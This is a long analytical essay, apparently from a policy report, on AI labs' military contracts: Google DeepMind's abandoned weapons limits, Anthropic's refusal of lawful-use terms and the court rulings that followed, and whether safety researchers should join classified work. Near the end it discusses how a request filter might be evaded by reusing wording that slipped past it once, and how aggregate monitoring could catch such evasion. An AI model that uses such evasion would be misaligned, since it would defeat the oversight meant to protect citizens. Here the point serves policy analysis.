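The institute's defence team had its own staff, partners and money, which may well have kept military secrets away from the civil researchers, much as separate laboratories did at American universities. But the defence and civil teams depended on the same government, and the same board and chief executive answered to it for both, so Kyle could influence the health programme without involving the defence team.

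Some civil research had other funders, such as the Lloyd's Register Foundation, which had given £10 million for work on data and engineering. But projects with private grants still relied on the institute's core grant for support such as office space, lawyers and computing help. In the staff meeting after Innes resigned, leaders reportedly said first that health and environmental research might continue with non-government money, and later that the institute had to concentrate on the government's priorities.

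Brackley, the invented lab, could make the same mistake. Suppose it accepts a charity's offer to replace the third of the safety team's budget that comes from the defence contract. The team's salaries are safe, but the company still provides the team's computers and decides which models it may study. If the Pentagon makes the next contract depend on what the whole company researches, Brackley's chief executive can comply by cutting the team's computing time. To prevent this, the charity would need to pay for the computers as well, and the team would need a written right to use the models.

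How long the money lasted would also matter. The EPSRC panel had recommended at least five years of core funding because yearly grants made it hard for the institute to plan, and the institute got a five-year award in 2024. A year later, Kyle was already raising the possibility of a review in 2026. An endowment would have been safer, as would a grant agreement that barred the funder from reopening the award on the grounds that it now preferred a different subject.

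## Did company limits on military use survive government pressure?

The Alan Turing Institute depended on government money, so its leaders had little to bargain with when a minister told them to change course. Google and Anthropic were in a much stronger position. Both had plenty of other customers and already had written limits on the military use of their AI when the Pentagon began to demand lawful-use clauses, which let the government use a model for any lawful purpose. By the end of 2026, Google had given up its limits and was supplying classified networks, while Anthropic had kept two of its limits and lost nearly all its classified work for the Pentagon.

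### DeepMind's promises, 2014 to 2025

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. According to Demis Hassabis, the co-founder who still runs it, the sale agreement specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Read literally, this promise ruled out software for army payrolls as well as for missiles. Turner describes what became of it and later promises in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

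The promise was also difficult to enforce. The parties to a contract can agree to change it or choose not to insist on it, and after the sale DeepMind's founders worked for the company that had made the promise. Hassabis would have had to threaten to sue his own employer. Researchers who joined DeepMind because of the promise had not signed the agreement, so they probably could not have sued.

DeepMind and Google made narrower commitments in 2018, this time in public. DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, now Google's chief scientist, also signed the pledge. Google's first AI principles ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. That year, Google's staff also forced the company out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse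 drone footage. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that management resisted at first but changed its mind after an open letter and several resignations.

Staff later tried to hold the company to these commitments. In 2024 a group at DeepMind wrote to its leaders, asking them to find out whether armies and weapons manufacturers were using Google's cloud services, cut off any military users, and set up a body to keep them out in future. Four people told Time that Google had done none of this after three months. Google responded to complaints about Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with the Israeli government, by saying that the contract did not cover classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

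On February 4, 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new AI principles for Google, which no longer prohibited weapons or surveillance. He then said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner points out that the two statements can't both be true. Hassabis may have meant that Google would still weigh harms against benefits in each case, but that alone doesn't rule anything out in advance.

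Google could drop its ban on weapons without anyone's consent because it had published the principles on its own authority, and no customer or regulator had a right to insist on them. It did so almost a year before Hegseth ordered lawful-use clauses into the Pentagon's AI contracts, so the company had already removed the conflicting rule when the pressure was heaviest.

### How Google signed the classified agreement

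In the early months of 2026, senior managers kept telling worried staff that Google would not give in to the Pentagon, according to a DeepMind researcher quoted in Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. More than 100 staff still urged Dean to refuse any military deal that allowed domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Dean had publicly criticised mass surveillance, and he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the government.

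In late April more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. More than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google signed the agreement on April 27, the same week.

Google did not announce the deal to its staff, who learned of it by passing news stories around group chats. Turner found out at 11:45 pm from a group on Signal, a messaging app. The closest thing to a warning was a note that Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had put in the middle of a routine newsletter that day. Walker wrote that the company strongly supported the "consensus" in the field on lawful use of AI, but did not mention a deal. (OpenAI and xAI had agreed to lawful-use terms by then, and the government had spent two months punishing Anthropic for refusing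 them.)

Google told Business Insider that the agreement was only an amendment to an existing contract. Companies rarely announce amendments, which may partly explain the silence. But the chief executive had just received a letter from 600 employees on this subject, so managers are very unlikely to have thought the amendment was routine. It included wording on surveillance and autonomous weapons but gave Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

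Staff protest worked in 2018 but failed in 2026, after several things had changed. Google had become much less tolerant of activism, and in 2024 it fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against Project Nimbus. Maven was a single project that Google could drop, whereas the 2026 agreement gave the military general access to the company's main models. By April 2026, every AI company had also seen what the government might do to one that refused. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most to Pichai.

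### The union bid and the resignations

In May, staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Fortune (2026) reported that recognition would cover about 1,000 people. The staff's demands included ethics oversight and a right to refuse projects. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the request was at a very early stage, there had been no vote to unionise, and the company valued constructive dialogue with employees.

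A right to refuse projects would let people object without giving up their salaries. It would work well for a drone contract, for example, where an engineer could ask for a transfer. It would do much less for researchers who improve Gemini, Google's main AI model, because the military uses it too. They would have to stop working on Gemini or leave the company.

Turner left on June 9. He complained that Google had relied on the good intentions of powerful people for oversight. Hassabis once wanted safety guarantees that didn't depend on trusting anyone, but later decided to build trust and keep a seat "at the table". Turner replies that Hassabis was at the table for all these decisions, and the agreement still contained no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. He now argues for binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and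 eventually for legislation.

Turner also thinks that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. Outsiders can't test this, since they don't know what Dean or Hassabis told Pichai in private. One of them may have prevented something worse. (Dean left Google by early August, but nothing public connects his departure to the deal.)

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at DeepMind, said on the day the news broke that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there. He resigned in October, about six months later. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reported that he told the BBC Google's oversight was "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified use. He also thought current models were not robust enough for it. In IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, he adds that Google seems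 to have little visibility into how the military uses its AI.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month after three years at the company, mainly because of Google's growing work with the American and Israeli militaries. In an internal letter quoted in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have a net positive impact on society. She spoke to the BBC despite restrictions in her employment contract. She said staff felt watched and described colleagues as "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk".

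Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process, which includes checking that they comply with its acceptable use policies and AI principles. It also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that strict policies prevent retaliation.

The first half of this reply is weak, because a contract for military AI complies with the principles much more easily now that they don't prohibit weapons. The evidence on retaliation is mixed. Turner and Kirsch both criticised the deal publicly in April, and Liguori spoke to Bloomberg about it under her own name, yet all three kept their jobs until they chose to leave. But people who remembered the Nimbus dismissals had good reason to be careful, and a policy against retaliation does little for someone who suspects they missed a promotion because of their criticism but can't prove it.

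These researchers were free to object, up to a point, but their objections did not change the deal. Leaving was the only sure way to stop contributing to it. Turner was unemployed when he wrote about his decision. DeepMind lost a safety researcher who had been willing to argue with its executives, so they may face less internal opposition in the next dispute of this kind.

### Anthropic refuses the lawful-use clause

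Anthropic's dispute began in autumn 2025, during talks with the Pentagon about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft wording about these two restrictions from December 4 to March 4.

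Amodei gave mainly practical reasons for the limits. Anthropic had concluded from Claude's training and testing that the model was not safe for either use. It believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a lawful use could still be one that legislators had never considered. Amodei said the limits came from what the company knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

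On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei in person. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Rita Lin, the judge in the case, later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential.

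Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

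The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4. Michael had just written a memorandum describing the company as hostile, but that morning he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here". Lin thought the email was hard to reconcile with the memorandum. The next day the Pentagon told all its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Treasury, the State Department and several other civilian agencies also quickly cut off Claude or cancelled their arrangements. The NNSA, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear weapons questions, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. It is unclear whether the orders covered the classifier, but they show that a dispute over military contracts could also interrupt cooperation on safety.

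More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the designation meant for them. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from customers connected to the Pentagon, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The measures never took full effect because Lin suspended them on March 26.

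Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned in a court brief that the government's punishment of Anthropic would discourage professional debate about how AI could go catastrophically wrong. A safety researcher at a company with Pentagon contracts might well hesitate to publish a paper arguing that models are unfit for some military task, having seen what happened to Anthropic when it said so.

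### Why two courts disagreed

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in two courts. Lin's court in California dealt with the orders by Trump and Hegseth and a designation under a 2010 procurement law. That law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly, had given it no chance to respond before punishing it, and had misused the 2010 law. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked but couldn't punish a company for criticising it.

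The second case was filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interference in how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

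On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design the model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. The majority held that the 2018 law depends on what a supplier does, whatever its motives. It said it had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of Lin's case, but it rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims in its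 own.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News reported.

The majority's reasoning matters for safety research because training a model to refuse harmful requests, one of the field's standard methods, can now count as evidence that a supplier is a security risk. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". This may overstate the danger, because the majority also relied on the unresolved contract dispute. A company that accepts the lawful-use clause and is open about its model's refusals probably has less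 to fear, but it has already given up the kind of limit that Anthropic was defending.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

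Both rulings apply for now. The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. A company that makes military aircraft can still use Claude to design its airliners, because Lin's ruling blocks the wider boycott. Civilian agencies can also use Anthropic's products.

### How completely did the Pentagon remove Claude?

The 180-day period ended on September 1, before the Pentagon had finished removing Claude from its classified systems. Nine days later, Michael told reporters that the change had "been great", as Vincent reported, and that relying on one company's model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that the removal is complete.

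On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for war activities, its supply chain or anything Anthropic had refused to do (exchange reproduced in Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His answer did not rule out other uses. In April, news reports cited in Lin's ruling said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because it could find and fix security flaws.

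The military had also continued to use Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, even while the government described Anthropic as a threat. This casts some doubt on how seriously officials took the risk, although any widely used product would take time to phase out.

### Who should decide what the military does with AI?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. There is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but nobody elected Amodei. If lawmakers have chosen to permit a kind of surveillance or weapon, a supplier that blocks it has overruled them. Joel Thayer, a lawyer at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline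 its business, but can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

A commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Few officers would want to depend on such a call during an attack. But Anthropic appears to have meant the exceptions as a concession, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any other role in operations.

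Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote in February that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that a company can still decide what it is willing to sell, especially when it thinks the product would fail. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without making military decisions.

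The Pentagon's argument is a good reason for it to buy from someone else. It is a much weaker reason to stop an airline from using Claude because the airline also carries soldiers, which is roughly what Hegseth's original order would have done. The argument is also stronger for autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon has detailed rules for testing, than for AI surveillance, where the law is old and calling a use lawful may do very little to settle whether it should be allowed.

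Michael also described Anthropic's limits too broadly in a more recent account of the dispute, telling CNBC that the company forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. The limits Anthropic refused to drop were narrower, and by January 2026 its Pentagon terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's stricter commercial terms, which might apply to a weapons manufacturer that buys Claude directly.

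### What held and what failed

| Limit on military use | What became of it | What it cost | Effect on research independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise in DeepMind's sale agreement (2014) | Google signed a classified military deal in 2026 | No known penalty for Google | People who had joined on the strength of it could leave or accept the change |
| Google's published AI principles (2018) | Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025 | Some of its researchers' trust | Staff could no longer cite a company rule when they objected |
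| Hassabis's seat at the table | No binding limit in the 2026 agreement | Some of his credibility with staff | Unknown, because his private advice is unknown |
| Staff protest | Worked in 2018, failed in 2026 | At least three researchers' jobs, which they gave up | Staff could object, but could be sure of refusing only by resigning |
| Refusal by Anthropic's leaders | Both limits were still in place in December 2026 | Nearly all its classified Pentagon work, some other business and two lawsuits | Published freely, but lost access to some government work |

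Anthropic's limits lasted because the people with the power to drop them wanted to keep them. Its safety researchers therefore didn't have to fight their own managers, though this was partly luck. At Google, the people who cared most about the limits were researchers, who didn't make the decision. An Anthropic employee who thought the company should accept the Pentagon's terms had no more say than a Google employee who thought the opposite, and Amodei or a successor could still change Anthropic's policy. Since November, Anthropic has also had public shareholders, who may be less patient about lost contracts.

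Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of certain uses but did not prevent those uses. Within months the Pentagon had replaced Claude with models from companies that accepted lawful-use terms. If Google had also refused, Claude would have been harder to replace, and the government would have had to consider punishing two of its main AI suppliers at once. Even then, the Pentagon could still have used models from OpenAI and xAI.

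A company that wants its limits to outlast its current leaders could give an outsider the power to enforce them. For example, Brackley, the invented lab, could give a charity the right to block any change to its ban on autonomous weapons, and enough money to go to court. That would correct the main weakness of DeepMind's sale agreement, which depended on people who became Google's employees. But the charity's officers would probably have no security clearances, yet they could affect a classified contract. The government could decide that Brackley was under outside influence and refuse it a facility clearance, or treat the ban as a supply chain risk on the reasoning the D.C. Circuit accepted in September.

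## Is safety research better off outside classified work or inside it?

A lab that accepts a classified contract has to decide whether its safety researchers will work on it. Brackley, the invented lab, could keep all 30 of them away, assign a large part of the team, or get security clearances for two and separate them strictly from the rest. The choice depends partly on whether defence money and secrecy change the work of researchers who never see classified material. Nobody seems to have measured this inside an AI company, so the nearest evidence comes from university grants, wartime patents and surveys.

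### What the Pentagon asks university researchers to study

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined the Pentagon's calls for research proposals. They downloaded 46,175 calls from a US government grants database and kept those from the Pentagon, ending up with 7,187 documents from 2007 to 2023. They used search tools and a statistical model that sorts text by topic to find calls worth reading closely.

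They found that even calls for basic research, which is supposed to be done without an application in mind, steer applicants towards military needs. The 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship invites "blue sky" ideas but requires the work to relate to long-term national security. In 2016, the fellowship's neuroscience topic included brain-machine devices to help people recover from brain injuries. In later calls, such devices were meant to connect soldiers with AI systems.

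Academics also influenced the Pentagon. New techniques tended to appear in the calls shortly after they became fashionable at universities. In 2017 and 2018 the Pentagon complained in some calls of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, and in several it told applicants not to use it. A few years later, it was stressing the importance of AI in calls for applied mathematics and materials science.

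Some of the calls cover subjects familiar to safety researchers. In 2022 DARPA asked for trustworthy autonomous systems, and described trust as key to the Pentagon's success in adopting them. Defence money could therefore fund more safety research while changing its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether soldiers should trust a system might apply for the same grant as someone who wants to persuade them to trust it.

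A call for proposals shows what an agency hopes to buy, but Widder and colleagues did not look at which projects won or what the winners did with the money. Professors are also good at using a sponsor's language to describe work they already wanted to do. Widder and colleagues are openly critical of military funding, though one of them acknowledges that it pays for part of his own work. Their study is good evidence that the Pentagon tries to steer open research, but it doesn't show how often the Pentagon succeeds. In a company, a customer's influence would pass through budgets and conversations between managers, which leave no public archive to search.

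### What secrecy did to wartime inventors

Secrecy is easier to study than influence, because the US patent office imposed it on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, for inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. Applicants could not disclose their inventions without permission. Almost all the secrecy orders ended on November 30, 1945, so an invention from 1941 might have stayed secret for four years and one from 1945 for only a few months.

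Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to estimate the effects of long secrecy. He compared the secret patents with ordinary ones from the same year and technical class, then checked whether the gap differed between early and late filings. This helps separate the effects of secrecy from the effects of officials choosing more important inventions to keep secret.

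Secrecy did some damage to inventors without a government research contract. Their secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. The gap was clearest among inventions filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so the ideas seem to have missed a generation of follow-up work but not to have been lost permanently. Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to leave the affected fields, and many had not returned by 1960. The policy did achieve its purpose, since new technical words from the secret patents became noticeably more common in books and other patents only once the orders ended.

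Gross found no detectable effect on citations for firms that had government research contracts. These firms could ask for permission to share an invention, for instance with a military supplier. An AI lab that signs a classified contract is more like these firms than like a small company that receives an unwelcome secrecy order. The study therefore gives less support than one might expect to the fear that classified work will hold back open safety research.

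The comparison may still understate the harm to AI safety research. Secrecy delayed patents from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years on average. A method for making rubber is still useful after that long, but a warning about an AI model may come after people have stopped using the model. A study of patents would also miss many safety findings, because they are warnings, which people don't patent.

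### What AI researchers say about defence work

Several surveys have asked AI researchers and engineers about military work. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed researchers who had papers at two leading machine learning conferences. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, surveyed AI professionals at US companies for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

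RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US military, surveyed software engineers soon afterwards, and CSET later compared the two sets of results. ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley* gives the dates of RAND's survey. In the newest and largest study, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues contacted people around the world who had written AI papers.

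| Who answered | When | Responses | What they thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at two machine learning conferences | September–October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 | 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics |
| AI professionals at US companies | March–May 2020 | 160 of about 4,000 | 38% felt positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40% neutral and under a quarter negative |
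| Software engineers, in the RAND survey | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 (about 1% of those contacted) | Most accepted a wide range of military uses, but 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised |
| Authors of AI papers in 92 countries | June–July 2024 | 4,260 of 99,516 | They were much keener on public funding of AI for health and education than for the military |

Most of these people seem to object to particular uses, not to the Pentagon as a customer. That is a reasonable position for an engineer who can choose between a logistics project and a weapons project, but it is much harder to act on when a lab supplies one general model for both. None of the surveys seems to have asked about work on such a model, and all took place before the Pentagon signed agreements with the four AI companies in July 2025.

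The surveys suggest that researchers care about their independence. In the CSET survey, 59% chose causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse Pentagon-funded work. The next most common worry was a lack of say over things like publishing and a project's aims. Respondents who had already worked on Pentagon-funded projects felt more positive about them. The experience may have reassured them, or people with doubts may never have joined, which can also happen with any separate unit for classified work.

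Only a small share of the people contacted replied, so those who feel strongly may be overrepresented. (CSET also gives different totals for its own survey in the later comparison, 164 responses and a response rate of 1.4%.) Survey answers are also a poor guide to what people will do. In 2019, 31% of the conference authors told Zhang and colleagues that they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Only a handful of Google's researchers are known to have left over its 2026 classified agreement, though that agreement was for general use and not specifically for such weapons.

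In early 2026, nearly 50 OpenAI employees and 175 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*. The Decoder later counted more than 900 Google employees who had publicly backed Anthropic's limits. That is a lot of people to publicly oppose an employer's customer, but it doesn't show what their colleagues think.

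Companies are less divided. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) finds that most commercial AI firms appear willing to work with the Pentagon, despite the publicity around Project Maven. Executives make that decision, so a firm can be willing even if its safety team is not.

### The case for refusing classified work

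The 600 Google employees who wrote to Sundar Pichai in April 2026 gave a simple reason for refusing all classified work. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", as Common Dreams' *600+ Workers Protest as Google Signs $200 Million Secret Pentagon AI Warfare* quoted. They were talking about the company, but the argument can be extended to its safety researchers:

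1. People outside a classified network can't check how the military uses a model there.
2. If a lab with respected safety researchers supplies the model, others will more readily believe that the use is safe.
3. Researchers shouldn't lend their reputations to something that the public can't check and that they may not be able to check themselves.
4. Safety researchers should therefore stay out of classified work and press their lab to refuse it.

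Outsiders can't check classified work. Cleared staff may be able to see a good deal of it, but everyone else has to rely on what they say.

It is less certain whether a safety team's reputation reassures people, since nobody appears to have measured this. OpenAI evidently thinks it does, because it offers its cleared safety researchers as one reason to trust its Pentagon agreement. Khlaaf and West (2025), both of the AI Now Institute, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the vocabulary of AI safety has a similar effect. They accuse AI labs of "safety revisionism", by which they mean giving weaker meanings to established terms from safety engineering.

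One of Khlaaf and West's examples is the "safety case". In fields such as defence and nuclear power, this is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. It starts from a threshold for acceptable risk. They complain that AI labs use the term for claims with no threshold and no specific use, such as that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe". An official used to the older meaning might approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

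Brackley's model, for example, summarises Secret intelligence reports. In a traditional safety case, Brackley might claim that the model leaves out a source's stated doubts in no more than one summary in 1,000, and then give the test results for that kind of report. If Brackley said only that it had tested the model extensively for dangerous behaviour, that could be true, but an intelligence officer would learn nothing from it about the summaries.

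Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. In the scale that Khlaaf and West reproduce, the lowest of four grades allows a failure rate of 1% to 10%, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons questions missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts in tests, which would put it in the lowest grade. The comparison gives an idea of how far apart the standards of the two fields can be, though it is a little harsh because the classifier is only one of several safeguards and the tests were preliminary.

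Khlaaf and West also object to who sets the safety standard. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide how much of it to accept. If a lab and a military customer agree privately that a model is safe enough, the public has no part in the decision. Company secrecy already makes such decisions hard to examine, and classification makes them harder to examine.

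In their April 2025 paper, they dismissed many claims about what AI could do as hype, but models have since become far more capable. They also treat alignment research as largely irrelevant to military safety, which is too sweeping. If a model hides its uncertainty from an intelligence analyst, that is both an alignment problem and a hazard in a military system. They don't identify any official whom the changed vocabulary misled into approving something unsafe. Their demand for a stated threshold and a specific use is still sound despite these objections, because it applies equally to weak and strong models.

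Refusing classified work rarely prevents it from being done, which is the main problem with the case for refusal. The Pentagon replaced Claude within months, and when Stanford banned classified research, much of it moved to other employers. If the most careful researchers refuse, soldiers and civilians may depend on a model that less careful people have tested.

A defender of refusal could reply that researchers outside classified work can still speak openly. Anthropic told a court and the public that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. A cleared researcher who had learned the same thing from a classified test might have had to keep quiet about it. A lab that refuses therefore gives up some knowledge of the classified use but keeps its freedom to discuss everything else. If several labs refuse together, the military also loses more by ignoring their objections.

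This reply works much better for a whole lab than for a safety team. Suppose Brackley sells its model to the Pentagon while all 30 of its safety researchers stay out. Brackley's sales staff can still show officials the team's published test results, so the researchers' reputations add credibility to classified work they never see. The researchers could reduce this problem by stating in every paper that their results don't cover the classified copy, but it would remain unless the lab refused the contract.

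### The case for taking part

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, accepted his company's Pentagon agreement without much enthusiasm. In his personal essay *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (March 2026), he wrote that he would rather AI companies concentrated on science, health and education, and that if someone had to do work related to weapons or spying, he would prefer that it not be his company. But given that the deal existed, he thought it could be used to build better protection against one of the dangers that worried him most, a government using AI to watch and control its own citizens.

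People who favour taking part expect the military to use advanced models whatever any one researcher decides. They argue that some faults will appear only in that use, with real documents and real users, and that only cleared people will be able to find and correct them, so the faults will remain if every safety researcher refuses a clearance.

Officials may need help to do this work. *AI and the Future of National Security* presents a survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. One respondent, quoted in IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, said policymakers depend on industry voices and have "no independent capacity for evaluation". That is a good reason to want competent testers inside classified work, but it is also a reason to worry if they work for the company that sells the model, because policymakers would still be depending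 on industry voices.

Barak thought people were paying too much attention to the wording of OpenAI's contract, and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built and its ability to monitor how the models behaved. He also argued that safeguards don't have to be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it happens on such a large scale.

A filter that detected only one improper request in 20 would probably miss a single request, but someone who made 100 would have less than a 1% chance of avoiding detection every time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006).

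However, this calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of being blocked, and in practice the requests might be nearly identical. If an analyst finds wording that gets past the filter once, it could get past 100,000 times. Barak's own example makes this worry more serious, because every request in it could look proper. He imagines AI agents doing the work of the US tax authority, and points out that an agent told to audit someone may have no way to know that an official chose the person for political reasons.

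The best answer is to monitor the requests together as well as individually. A monthly count of the different Americans who appear in them might reveal surveillance that isn't visible in any single request, since an investigation of one spy ring doesn't normally need 100,000 names. Barak suggests something similar when he says that AI can scale up oversight just as it can scale up surveillance. But someone has to be able to read the count, recognise a problem and act on it, and on a classified network that person needs a clearance and a need to know.

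Barak expected clearances to complicate the work. He accepted that OpenAI couldn't report everything, but thought it should at least be public about its process. The safeguards may be excellent, but nine months later OpenAI still hasn't published enough about them or its cleared researchers for outsiders to apply the test he proposed.

Critics can also question the claim that the military will use the models anyway. Each lab can justify its own contract by pointing to the others, and if they all do so, they bring about the situation they call inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the largest labs, whose models are the hardest to replace. It is weaker now that the Pentagon also has agreements with suppliers of open models, which it can run itself. If the leading labs all refused, classified networks would probably still have AI, but it might not be as good.

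Testing a dangerous use may also make it more likely. Barak expected that OpenAI's models might eventually help people select targets, and wanted very extensive testing before that happened. If a safety team then found that the model made few mistakes, the Pentagon would have a much stronger case for using it. A researcher who thinks AI should never help choose targets, however accurate it becomes, should therefore not take the job, but one who objects only because the models make too many mistakes has a good reason to go inside and measure them.

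### Could a small cleared team do better?

A compromise would be to assign a few safety researchers to classified work and keep everyone else out of it. At Brackley, the two cleared researchers would work full-time on the classified side instead of dividing their week, while the other 28 continued to publish. The open team would have no secrets to guard, and the lab would still have somebody watching the classified copy. No published study seems to have followed a team like this, so the arrangement has to be judged by what the team's members could do.

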